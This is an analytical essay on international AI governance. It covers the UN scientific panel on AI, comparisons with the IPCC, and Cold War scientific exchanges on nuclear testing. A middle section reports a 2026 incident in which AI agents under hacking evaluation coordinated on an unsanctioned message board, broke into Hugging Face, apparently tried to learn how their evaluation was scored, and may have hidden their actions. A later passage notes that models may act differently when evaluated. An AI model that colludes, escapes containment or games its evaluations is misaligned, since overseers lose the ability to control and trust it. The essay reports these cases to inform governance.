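Bengio chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the report covers seven areas, including AI science, the economy, security, human rights and child safety, and its "central warning" is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

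This suggests the Carnegie group was wrong to expect a scientist-led UN report to play down the risks. The group may have been right about legitimacy, since the government that objected most strongly to the panel has more advanced AI under its jurisdiction than any other.

The panel has to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. UN News wrote in Global Issues' *Putting humans at the centre* (2026) that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". Its members can tell a government that safety tests depend heavily on the developers being tested, but the government decides whether to require independent tests. António Guterres, who was not bound by this restriction, urged leaders to act on the evidence "together, and without delay", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

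Some critics thought the panel had been too cautious. The Manushya Foundation (2026), a human rights group, credited the members with gathering "damning evidence" of economic concentration in AI, but complained that they had avoided "a conclusion with teeth" and proposed market-friendly remedies instead.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the panel's attempt to be neutral at all. He argued that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it, which makes it harder to hold them responsible. He also pointed out that elsewhere in the report the members attribute harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", so they do not ignore the role of people entirely.

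Salvaggio is right that scientists make political choices when they define a subject or decide which risk to discuss first. Still, panels have a practical reason to withhold recommendations. A government that opposes a licensing scheme will look for faults in any report that proposes one, and may dispute findings it would otherwise have accepted.

A comparison with the IPCC shows where governments have influence over the two AI bodies.

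| Point of control | IPCC | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Governments and organisations nominate authors, an elected bureau selects them | Chair leads the writers; 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers | Secretary-General recommends members, General Assembly appoints them |
| Questions | Governments agree on the outline | Governments gave the mandate at Bletchley, the report's leaders narrowed it | Assembly limits the scope to non-military AI, members choose within it |
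| Text | Experts write it, governments approve the summary | Writers decide after hearing from advisers | Members decide, without UN approval |
| Use | Governments draw on it in climate talks | Governments can discuss it at AI summits | Governments discuss it at the Global Dialogue |

Governments have most of their influence over both AI bodies before the writing starts. This protects the findings, but it also means that no minister has had to attend a week of debate on them and then accept them.

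### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

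The UN panel made this the subject of its first thematic brief, a short assessment it can publish between annual reports. It released the brief on 21 September, about two months after the break-in, as world leaders gathered in New York. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarises the brief's finding that three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

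The members offered two explanations. The simpler one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not advancing as fast as capabilities. The more worrying one was that current training methods can give agents aims that nobody intended, and that such agents may break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. If the second explanation is right, stronger containment during the test would have stopped this break-in without removing its cause, and a more capable agent might still get past it.

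The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not take the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It reviewed practices from other risky fields, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security between states.

A full IPCC cycle that began on the day of the break-in would end in 2032 or 2033. At the rates in the UN panel's preliminary report, the length of tasks that AI agents can handle would have doubled at least ten times by then, so any advice on how to contain the agents of 2026 would be mostly out of date.

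The comparison somewhat favours the UN panel, because a brief about one incident takes much less work than an assessment of the world's climate. The preliminary report is a better test, and the members finished it in four months. Producing the brief quickly also had drawbacks. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version". METR, a small research organisation, had published its own investigation a month earlier.

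The panel contributed by giving every government an account of the break-in from experts appointed by the General Assembly. A minister in Kenya or Chile might never have heard of METR and has good reason to be wary of an account from OpenAI.

The brief also somewhat strained the rule against recommendations. In the announcement, panel member Qinghua Lu said, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones," which is close to advice. Three weeks later Bengio, the panel's co-chair, signed the open letter calling for an international body on containment. He was free to do so as a scientist, but an official who wants to dismiss the panel as a pressure group can now cite his signature.

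### Can the panel show that it is independent?

Four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. The panel's *Panel Members* page lists people who work at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. It also lists Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business and now directs a Chinese laboratory. None of the 40 members lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer.

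Companies' inside knowledge is a good reason to include some people from industry on the panel, and four members out of 40 could not outvote the rest. But a panel that includes them needs clear rules on when a member must declare an interest or leave the room, and the Assembly did not set any.

In the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all the member governments sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The governments that created the AI panel couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted what Oweke calls a "vague resolution" and left the procedures open. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to write the rules and then apply them while the members, who met mostly online, were preparing their first report.

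A week after that report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, wrote on the website Tech Policy Press that it did not establish the panel's independence. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. They made four main complaints:

- The panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of interest for individual members.
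- It presented a smooth consensus, noting only that "no member endorses every point", although its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement.
- It warned that developers assess their own products, but relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.
- It put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harm that existing systems do, without explaining why.

Tucker and colleagues said that none of this was evidence of capture. They wanted the panel to publish its methods, records of deliberation, competing views and members' interests, and to have a standing committee handle conflicts of interest. They asked governments and the UN to pool donations, so that no country's money could be linked to particular work, and to separate the secretariat from the scientific work.

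The complaint about disclosure is the hardest to answer. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. Even the IPCC, which keeps its declarations confidential, has a committee to review them. A panel with 40 members could adopt any of these practices within weeks.

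Their objection to the panel's sources is fair but hard to remedy, because outsiders have so little data on the most capable models. The panel could at least explain how it accounts for a developer's interest in a good score. The Hugging Face break-in makes the emphasis on frontier AI look more reasonable than it may have on 8 July, when the critique appeared. But that doesn't explain how the members chose their priorities, and some of the same people helped choose them for both reports. Bengio leads both, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who sit on the UN panel, were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report.

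The panel does not appear to have replied directly. Its September announcement answers one of the questions, stating that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings need no UN review or approval, but it gives no information about members' interests. A few days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in the Byline Times article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

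Who runs the secretariat is also a sensitive matter. Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it, because the office has its own policy aims, and preferred to draw on many UN agencies. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, under the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, with some members from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. No evidence has emerged that Gill's staff changed a finding, but governments had wanted an arrangement that would not raise that question.

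### Governments return to the argument

States also began to argue over the panel's future before its first year ended. In late November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft expressed support for the panel and the Global Dialogue. It also provided for a review of their first year "in an intergovernmental format", according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, and included passages on technology transfer and "digital sovereignty".

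The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, called the draft an attempt to influence a separate UN process before that process had properly begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure. Mexico voted in favour but asked other governments to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Russia said it had removed the most contentious passages and had not intended to split the consensus.

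Switzerland and Norway had welcomed the panel in February and voted against this text in November, which suggests they were objecting to what Russia had attached. Whatever Russia's motives, governments had begun to bargain over the panel. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. A review by governments could be harmless, or it could become the channel for influence that richer countries refused to create in 2025.

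### Have governments acted on either report?

The clearest sign of the safety report's influence came in May 2024, when ministers at the Seoul summit relied on the interim version. Governments had asked for the report at the previous summit. Nine months after Seoul, governments at the Paris summit largely passed over the full version. Max Tegmark said they should at least have addressed the security concerns in it, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

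The UN panel has had less time. Tucker and colleagues worry that the panel could encourage governments to intervene rashly by describing existing rules as inadequate for frontier models. Their example is an American export-control order of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. But the order came before the panel had published anything, so it is better evidence that governments will act without waiting for a scientific assessment.

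The timing of the September agreement between Trump and Xi is little evidence that the panel influenced it. News of their planned dialogue came five days after the panel's brief, but five days is a short time in diplomacy, the break-in had already given both governments a reason to talk, and one of them had voted against appointing the panel. The two leaders also agreed on an alert system for AI incidents, which resembles the incident reporting that the panel had discussed.

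Even if either report did influence a decision, the influence would be hard to trace. The scientists at the IDAIS meetings asked for a third of research budgets, and anyone can check whether they got it. The two reports make no recommendations, so there are no requests to check. Both also bring together existing research, so an official who adopts one of their conclusions could have found it elsewhere.

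The IPCC's early years are a reason for patience with the AI panel. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, two years after the IPCC's first assessment. The AI panel's next annual report is due in time for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. If American and Chinese delegates there accept the same account of what AI systems can do, the panel will have achieved something useful without recommending anything, even if the delegates still argue about policy.

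## Did exchanges among scientists change what rival states did in the Cold War?

Supporters of scientist-led exchange look to the Cold War as a model, much as supporters of government-appointed panels look to the IPCC. American and Soviet scientists kept meeting during the nuclear arms race, and their governments signed several treaties. Gardels, who presents the AI safety dialogues as heirs to those meetings, gives the scientists some of the credit for the treaties. They may well deserve it, but a crisis, a new leader or public protest could also have led to the treaties. To judge the scientists' influence, we need to know whether they gave governments something they would otherwise have lacked, and whether governments used it.

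| Exchange | Who took part | Who authorised it | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash conferences, from 1957 | Scientists from both blocs | Organisers invited them; communist states chose their own delegates | Signed treaties in 1963, 1968 and 1972, for several reasons |
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Experts from four Western and four Eastern states | Their governments | Opened test-ban talks, then disputed the findings |
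| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–96 | Experts from more than 20 states | The disarmament conference in Geneva | Used its work in the 1996 test-ban treaty |
| Seismic monitoring, from 1986 | An American environmental group and seismologists from both countries | Soviet government approved it, US government gave permits | US House of Representatives voted to restrict tests |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Official teams | Both governments | Brought a 1974 treaty into force in 1990 |
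| Black Sea experiment, 1989 | American and Soviet physicists | Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev backed it | No treaty is known to have used it |

### Pugwash and the treaties

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto in which Albert Einstein and other eminent scientists urged colleagues to meet to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Two years later 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, at a conference paid for by the businessman Cyrus Eaton. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how the organisers handpicked the participants, kept the discussions confidential and hoped to pass ideas quietly to governments. By the early 1960s Western governments had begun to find the conferences useful, and people close to power attended, including Henry Kissinger and the British scientist Solly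 Zuckerman.

British Pugwash (2025), the national branch, writes that many people credit the Pugwash conferences with laying the foundations for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and later agreements. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019), an outside review, found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash helped make possible both the 1963 treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, according to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The review also warns that the privacy of the conferences and the organisation's complicated structure make research difficult. Kraft and Sachse add that Pugwash's leaders preferred to settle sensitive business in person or by telephone, so historians have few documents with which to trace an idea from a conference to a minister.

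The evidence that scientists' exchanges had an effect is better for 1972 than for 1963. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty strictly limited both countries' defences against missiles. American scientists favoured such limits because a country that could shoot down a retaliatory strike would have less to fear from starting a war. Soviet participants in Pugwash did not accept this reasoning at first, and the Americans worked hard to persuade them, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*. A case study, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, concludes that the conversations probably had an effect, because some participants changed their minds and the Soviet scientists among them went on to influence policymakers. This is the kind of learning Haas had in mind when he wrote about epistemic communities. But Pugwash is the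 most famous example of Track 2 talks, so one success there is weak evidence of how often such talks work.

The 1963 treaty has more rival explanations. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments. Between then and August 1963, another private citizen, Norman Cousins, carried messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Many people also feared radioactive fallout from tests. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who took part in later exchanges, thinks politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged (von Hippel, 2025, in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*). The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed underground tests. Scientists from the two sides had failed to agree on how well those could be detected.

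### The Geneva experts and the new data

Those scientists had agreed in 1958. President Dwight Eisenhower had refused to hold political talks on a test ban until experts settled how to monitor one. Khrushchev objected that experts could not solve political problems, but gave way that May (Barth 1998, *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*). Experts from the United States, Britain, France and Canada then met in Geneva in July and August with colleagues from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article for the CIA, Scoville called the meeting in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West.

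Governments chose the delegates and the question. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, promised his scientists complete authority to treat the question as purely technical. But the delegation reflected the political split in Washington, with an opponent of a test ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman, James Fisk.

Underground tests were the hardest to detect, and the experts had seismic data from only one, a small American explosion called Rainier. They still agreed that a monitoring system was technically feasible. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a plan for about 170 control posts, which would identify 90 per cent of seismic events equivalent to explosions of 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, and the two sides already disagreed about how many there would be, with the Soviets estimating 20 a year and the Americans 100.

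Diplomats began negotiating on 31 October 1958. That month the United States finished a new series of tests called Hardtack II, in which five underground explosions produced useful seismic data. Fisk told American officials that these data were considerably more reliable than those from Rainier, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The new data suggested that small explosions would be much harder to identify than the experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data, then sent scientists to a second technical meeting in November 1959.

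The scientists at that meeting disagreed about how strongly an explosion of a given size would shake the ground:

American formula: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet formula: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

M is the seismic magnitude and Y is the explosive yield in kilotons. For a 22-kiloton explosion, the formulas give magnitudes of about 5.0 and 5.1. For a 1-kiloton explosion, log Y is zero and the magnitudes are 3.65 and 4.2. The larger gap matters a great deal because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. The Americans estimated that monitors would have to distinguish a 1-kiloton test from about 25,000 earthquakes a year. The Soviets estimated 3,000, and the experts of 1958 had estimated 10,000.

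Each side could defend its formula. The Soviet scientists left out data from the smaller explosions and from stations at distances where they considered the readings unreliable. The Americans used all the data and accused the Soviets of distorting the numbers. The delegations also argued about whether the American seismographs were good enough, and about a new theory that exploding a bomb in a huge cavern could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

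Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, but this is not clear evidence of politicisation. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who supported arms control, defended the cavern theory even though it made a test ban harder to achieve. The American scientists' instructions did not tell them to stress disagreements, and Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The data were uncertain enough for scientists on each side to reach the conclusion their government preferred.

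The 1958 conference led governments to open negotiations, but it may also have made agreement harder. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* reports that Dulles passed on a theory that the friendly talks had shown the Soviet Union how far behind it was in nuclear weapons. If the theory was right, Soviet leaders would have had a new reason to continue testing. The dispute had a more useful result, as the American defence department then increased funding for seismology more than thirtyfold.

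### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped underground nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but President Ronald Reagan was not interested. Scientists on both sides wanted to show that outsiders could monitor a ban. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is the fullest account of what followed, written by three scientists who took part.

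Soviet and American scientists needed government approval to monitor nuclear tests together. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had proposed a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions and told a conference in Copenhagen, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it." At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, suggested that the NRDC and the Academy run seismic stations around the two countries' test sites. Velikhov sought his government's approval over a weekend before signing the agreement. The NRDC needed American permits to ship the equipment and to put stations on federal land in Nevada.

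American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986 and began setting up three stations around the main Soviet test site. Their instruments were sensitive to higher frequencies than standard earthquake instruments, which made explosions easier to recognise. Soviet seismologists went to Nevada two years later. The teams also set off chemical explosions near the sites to learn how well the local rock carried seismic waves.

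The political effect came quickly in the House of Representatives. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop, worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure to stop American tests above 1 kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The House passed it in August 1986. It took another six years to win enough support in the Senate for a halt to testing. The resulting law, which President George H. W. Bush signed in October 1992, also required the government to negotiate a complete test ban.

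Cochran and his colleagues are describing their own achievement, but parts of the causal chain are clear. The monitoring gave Americans who wanted a test ban evidence that the Soviet Union would let foreign scientists work near its test site, and a participant helped turn that evidence into legislation. The monitoring cannot explain Gorbachev's halt to testing, which began eleven months before the seismologists arrived. The Soviet Union had also dissolved by 1992, so the later law could owe more to the end of the Cold War than to the three seismic stations.

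### Bombs, a warship and a uranium sale

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was an official project in which each government let the other's experts measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not enter into force until December 1990, according to NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty*. Bucknall and colleagues write that the experiment helped to advance arms control agreements, which is consistent with the treaty entering into force two years later. The private seismologists may have made such access easier for both governments to accept, though von Hippel and colleagues do not claim that they did.

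The Black Sea experiment was the more daring piece of private diplomacy. The Soviet Union wanted limits on American cruise missiles launched from ships, but American negotiators said nobody could tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one without intrusive inspections. Cochran and Velikhov agreed to test this claim. With Gorbachev's backing, Velikhov borrowed the Soviet cruiser Slava, which had a nuclear-armed missile on board, for 5 July 1989. A Soviet detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons from the warhead at distances of up to 70 metres, and American physicists measured its gamma rays from the deck.

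The demonstration weakened a technical argument against limits, but von Hippel and colleagues do not credit it with any agreement. Nuclear archaeology, in which scientists examine the graphite in an old reactor to estimate how much plutonium it produced, had a similar result. An American laboratory found the method accurate, but negotiators had no use for it, and governments have not written it into an arms control agreement.

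A better example of influence began at a workshop in Washington in October 1991, when Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, diluting the uranium from surplus warheads and selling it as fuel for power stations. Mikhailov liked the idea and soon became Russia's minister for atomic energy. Neff published the proposal in the New York Times and won support in Washington. From 1993 to 2013, the resulting deal turned 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads into roughly half the fuel for American nuclear power stations.

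The causal claim is unusually strong in this case because the idea, the person who proposed it and the official who took it up are all known. It helped that the deal offered both sides more than most arms control proposals do. Russia earned about $17 billion, and the United States got fuel as well as security.

### Twenty years of preparation

The Group of Scientific Experts had official status from the start. After a meeting of experts in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a standing group with a clear political mandate. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, a body of governments, created the group to work out how countries could jointly detect and identify seismic events. It included experts from the United States, India, Pakistan and both German states. Soviet experts missed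 the first session but joined soon afterwards.

The group did not have to decide whether a test ban was a good idea. It worked out which stations a monitoring network would need, how they would send their data and what data centres should do with it. It then ran three worldwide tests:

- In 1984 stations exchanged short summaries of the signals they had detected, mostly over the telegraph links that weather services used.
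- In 1991 they also exchanged much larger recordings of the signals, which experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed.
- From 1995 to 2000 they tested a prototype of a single international data centre.

Console, an Italian seismologist in the group, notes that the data came mainly from natural earthquakes. This let rivals practise together without revealing much about their weapons. They could also find out whether the system worked before anyone had to rely on it.

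*NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, reports that governments drew heavily on this work when they finally negotiated a complete test ban between 1994 and 1996. Frode Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary, so he has an interest in its reputation, but the treaty's monitoring network is good evidence that he is right. The network later detected the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and all six North Korean tests from 2006 to 2017.

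The negotiators also agreed that the treaty's staff would collect and process the data, but that each member state would decide for itself whether another had cheated. Governments could therefore share a technical system without giving scientists authority to accuse them.

The group had no such effect on when governments acted. It worked for 18 years before negotiations began, and it could not make governments ratify the resulting treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, but it has not entered into force because nine of the countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. Von Hippel and colleagues write that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has still complied with its ban on nuclear tests since 1998, although the Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of small tests.

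### Evangelista and access to leaders

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed forces* (1999) is the best-known scholarly argument that these exchanges changed Soviet policy. Evangelista, an American political scientist, used Russian archives and interviews to study policy on nuclear tests, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev to Boris Yeltsin. He concluded that transnational networks were at times crucial in moving Soviet leaders towards moderate responses, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society.

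Evangelista's argument depends on scientists' access to leaders. In the centralised Soviet system, a scientist whom the leadership trusted could reach the people who decided policy more easily than a Western scientist could. Western scientists were freer to criticise their governments but often had less access to them. Evangelista called this the "paradox of state strength". The NRDC project fits this well. Velikhov, who had travelled to Britain with Gorbachev in 1984 and become a close adviser, got approval in a weekend, while his American partners' allies in Congress needed six years.

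Archives are better evidence than memoirs, though officials and scientists also write documents for a purpose. One of Evangelista's most valuable sources was a 1972 report by the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, who was trying to justify continued government support and so had good reason to make the conferences sound influential.

A more basic objection is that the Soviet participants were hardly independent. *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher, 2020) shows that in the early years the Academy's leadership usually told them before each Pugwash conference to follow the party line. Kraft and Sachse write that communist governments picked reliable scientists, briefed them before meetings and questioned them afterward. In a 1982 letter described in *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, the dissident Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov called the delegates "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic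 bureaucratic machine." The US State Department interfered too, barring members of an arms control advisory board in the early 1960s from pursuing separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

State control weakens the claim that Pugwash was a meeting of independent minds, but it doesn't refute Evangelista's argument. If Moscow trusted a delegate enough to send him abroad, it might also listen to him when he came home. Lüscher himself found that the conferences were more than propaganda. But outsiders could never be sure whether a Soviet scientist agreed because of the evidence or because he had been told to.

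The objection about timing is stronger. Velikhov and Sagdeev were already discussing arms control with American physicists before Gorbachev came to power in 1985, but the dramatic experiments came afterwards. The Group of Scientific Experts also had to wait for governments to want a treaty. Some conservatives credit Reagan's hard line with the Soviet collapse. Abrams (2001) treats that explanation as mythology in *Unarmed Forces*, a review of Evangelista's book. But the arms race could have given Gorbachev a reason to seek a way out, and scientists could have helped him find one.

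The record supports a modest version of Evangelista's thesis. Scientists seem to have changed what Soviet policymakers wanted on missile defence. More often, they gave leaders who already wanted an agreement a way to verify it, which could save years when the opportunity came.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so other countries can detect a test even if it was meant to be secret. In September 1979, seismometers in Norway recorded a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan. Training a dangerous AI model produces no comparable signal, so outsiders need access to the model, the chips or the developer's records to check what the model can do. This is why the scientists in Venice asked for research on verification.

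AI is therefore more like the warhead on the Slava, which physicists could detect only from close by and with its owner's consent. An AI model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being evaluated, even if nobody arranged for it to do so, whereas a country that wanted to hide a nuclear test had to dig a cavern.

During the Cold War, governments owned the bombs, test sites and warships, so Gorbachev could order his navy to lend Velikhov a cruiser. Private companies own most of the leading AI models, so a scientist who persuades a president may still have to persuade OpenAI or Alibaba, or wait for a law that compels them. But company researchers who attend a scientific meeting can change how their employers test models without waiting for a treaty.

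American and Chinese AI researchers also have much closer ties than Cold War weapons scientists did. Bucknall and colleagues point to Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia, where in 2015 a team developed deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI. Such ties make it easier to find people who trust one another, but they also add to governments' fear of leaks.

Evangelista's paradox may still apply, since the IDAIS scientists have better access in China, but there is no sign yet that any of them has influence over Xi Jinping comparable to Velikhov's over Gorbachev. Von Hippel and colleagues write that the governments in Beijing, Moscow and Washington have not welcomed independent scientists' ideas on nuclear weapons, but that this could change as unexpectedly as Soviet policy did in 1985.

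The hardest difference to overcome is that AI changes much faster than seismology. The Group of Scientific Experts took eight years to run its first worldwide test, and in that time earthquakes and explosions went on producing the same kinds of waves. An AI test designed eight years ago would be useless for today's agents. Even in seismology, new data upset the Geneva experts' findings within months. Scientists preparing for an AI agreement would probably do better to start with things that go out of date slowly, such as a common format for incident reports or a way to count chips, and to revise their tests of models much more often than the seismologists had to.

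## Can technical forums stay out of political contests?

The Group of Scientific Experts kept working through the last years of the Cold War partly because its members discussed seismic stations and data formats rather than whether to ban nuclear tests. Many AI forums also do narrow technical work, such as comparing test results, reviewing papers or writing standards. If a narrow subject keeps politics out, scientists from rival states could accomplish a good deal in these forums even while their governments are at odds.

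Recent disputes suggest that a narrow subject makes it easier to agree on a text but does little to settle who may take part. Governments have mostly influenced technical forums through sanctions law, membership and money, which work the same way however technical the subject is.

### A network of ten

The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network called them "technical organisations" in its mission statement.

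China's absence is the most obvious political fact about the network, but it isn't clear that anyone kept China out. The network grew out of the Seoul summit's statement on safety science, which China had not joined. But Kenya became a member without having signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul, so the founders were willing to look beyond the signatories. The members were all safety institutes or "government mandated offices", and in November 2024 China had no obvious candidate of either kind.

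A few months before the launch, Chatham House urged the network to grow and draw on more diverse views. In February 2026 the network still had ten members, according to the AI Security Institute.

Politics is easier to see in the AI safety network's change of name after a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, when Britain also became its coordinator. The UK government attributed the "re-focus" to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. In *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, Hersey and Yoo (2025) treated the change as part of a trend. The new name also drops "institutes" and describes a method, "measurement, evaluation and science", rather than a purpose.

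The members may have dropped "safety" from the group's name because an American administration that dislikes talk of AI safety can more comfortably belong to a group devoted to measurement. This guess about their motives is reasonable because the British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their own names. If it is right, the change seems worthwhile to keep the country with the most advanced models in the group, as long as the members continue testing the same things.

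So far, technical forums seem to be staying out of political contests. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a joint exercise in which institutes tested how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. They wanted a better testing method they could all use, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Korean or Swahili.

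The UN's scientific panel has since found that AI works less well and less safely in many languages with little training data. Future Ethics' *UN AI for Good 2026* (2026) repeats the panel's example of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia with seven to nine million speakers. AI systems translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and mixed up "antibiotics" with "insecticide". A tester who doesn't read Tigrinya would miss both errors, so institutes in different countries can do this testing better by working together.

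The Australian list includes every member of the network except the United States. One absence is weak evidence of a policy, since institutes presumably join the exercises that suit them. But China is missing too, and Chinese testers would have been particularly useful in an exercise about languages. The list therefore omits the two countries with the most powerful developers, even though the subject was about as uncontroversial as any in AI safety.

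The American institute's position at home is also uncertain. Tanner and colleagues note that the executive order of June 2026 put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the government's early access to new models and gave NIST, the institute's parent agency, a consultative role. They could not tell whether this arrangement would contribute to the institute's own evaluations or run in parallel with them. If other agencies get the models first and keep what they learn secret, the American institute will have less to share with the network.

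### China's association and the offer in Geneva

China's nearest equivalent to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in 2025, after the network formed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the Chinese government probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. The government's immediate priority was economic growth through AI, and that priority could conflict with the association's international work on safety. Carnegie also saw obstacles in the Trump administration's emphasis on opportunity and in hawkish attitudes in both China and the United States.

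The association has at least hosted discussions of AI safety. According to Concordia AI, it organised the World AI Conference's first plenary session on the subject, in Shanghai in July 2025, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A year later it held a private discussion in Shanghai of evaluation, standards and cooperation, described in Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The network's members work on these subjects too, but a private discussion falls far short of a joint test.

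CAICT, the state-affiliated institute behind the Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments, made a more concrete offer. In July 2026, at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, it launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems. (Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can adapt it to many tasks.) Tanner and colleagues report that CAICT asked organisations around the world to pool their testing abilities and benchmarking resources.

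The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, runs the summit, so CAICT could make its offer without belonging to anyone's network. The ITU also held an open workshop there on testing methods and international benchmarks. That is a sensible place to invite partners and also gives CAICT a chance to influence which tests other countries adopt, though this need not make the tests worse.

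CAICT has experience to offer. It tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025, and works with a Chinese industry alliance to get developers to take part. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of a newsletter that translates and discusses Chinese writing on AI, found some of CAICT's tests very interesting and noted that they identified high risks, but CAICT anonymised most of the results.

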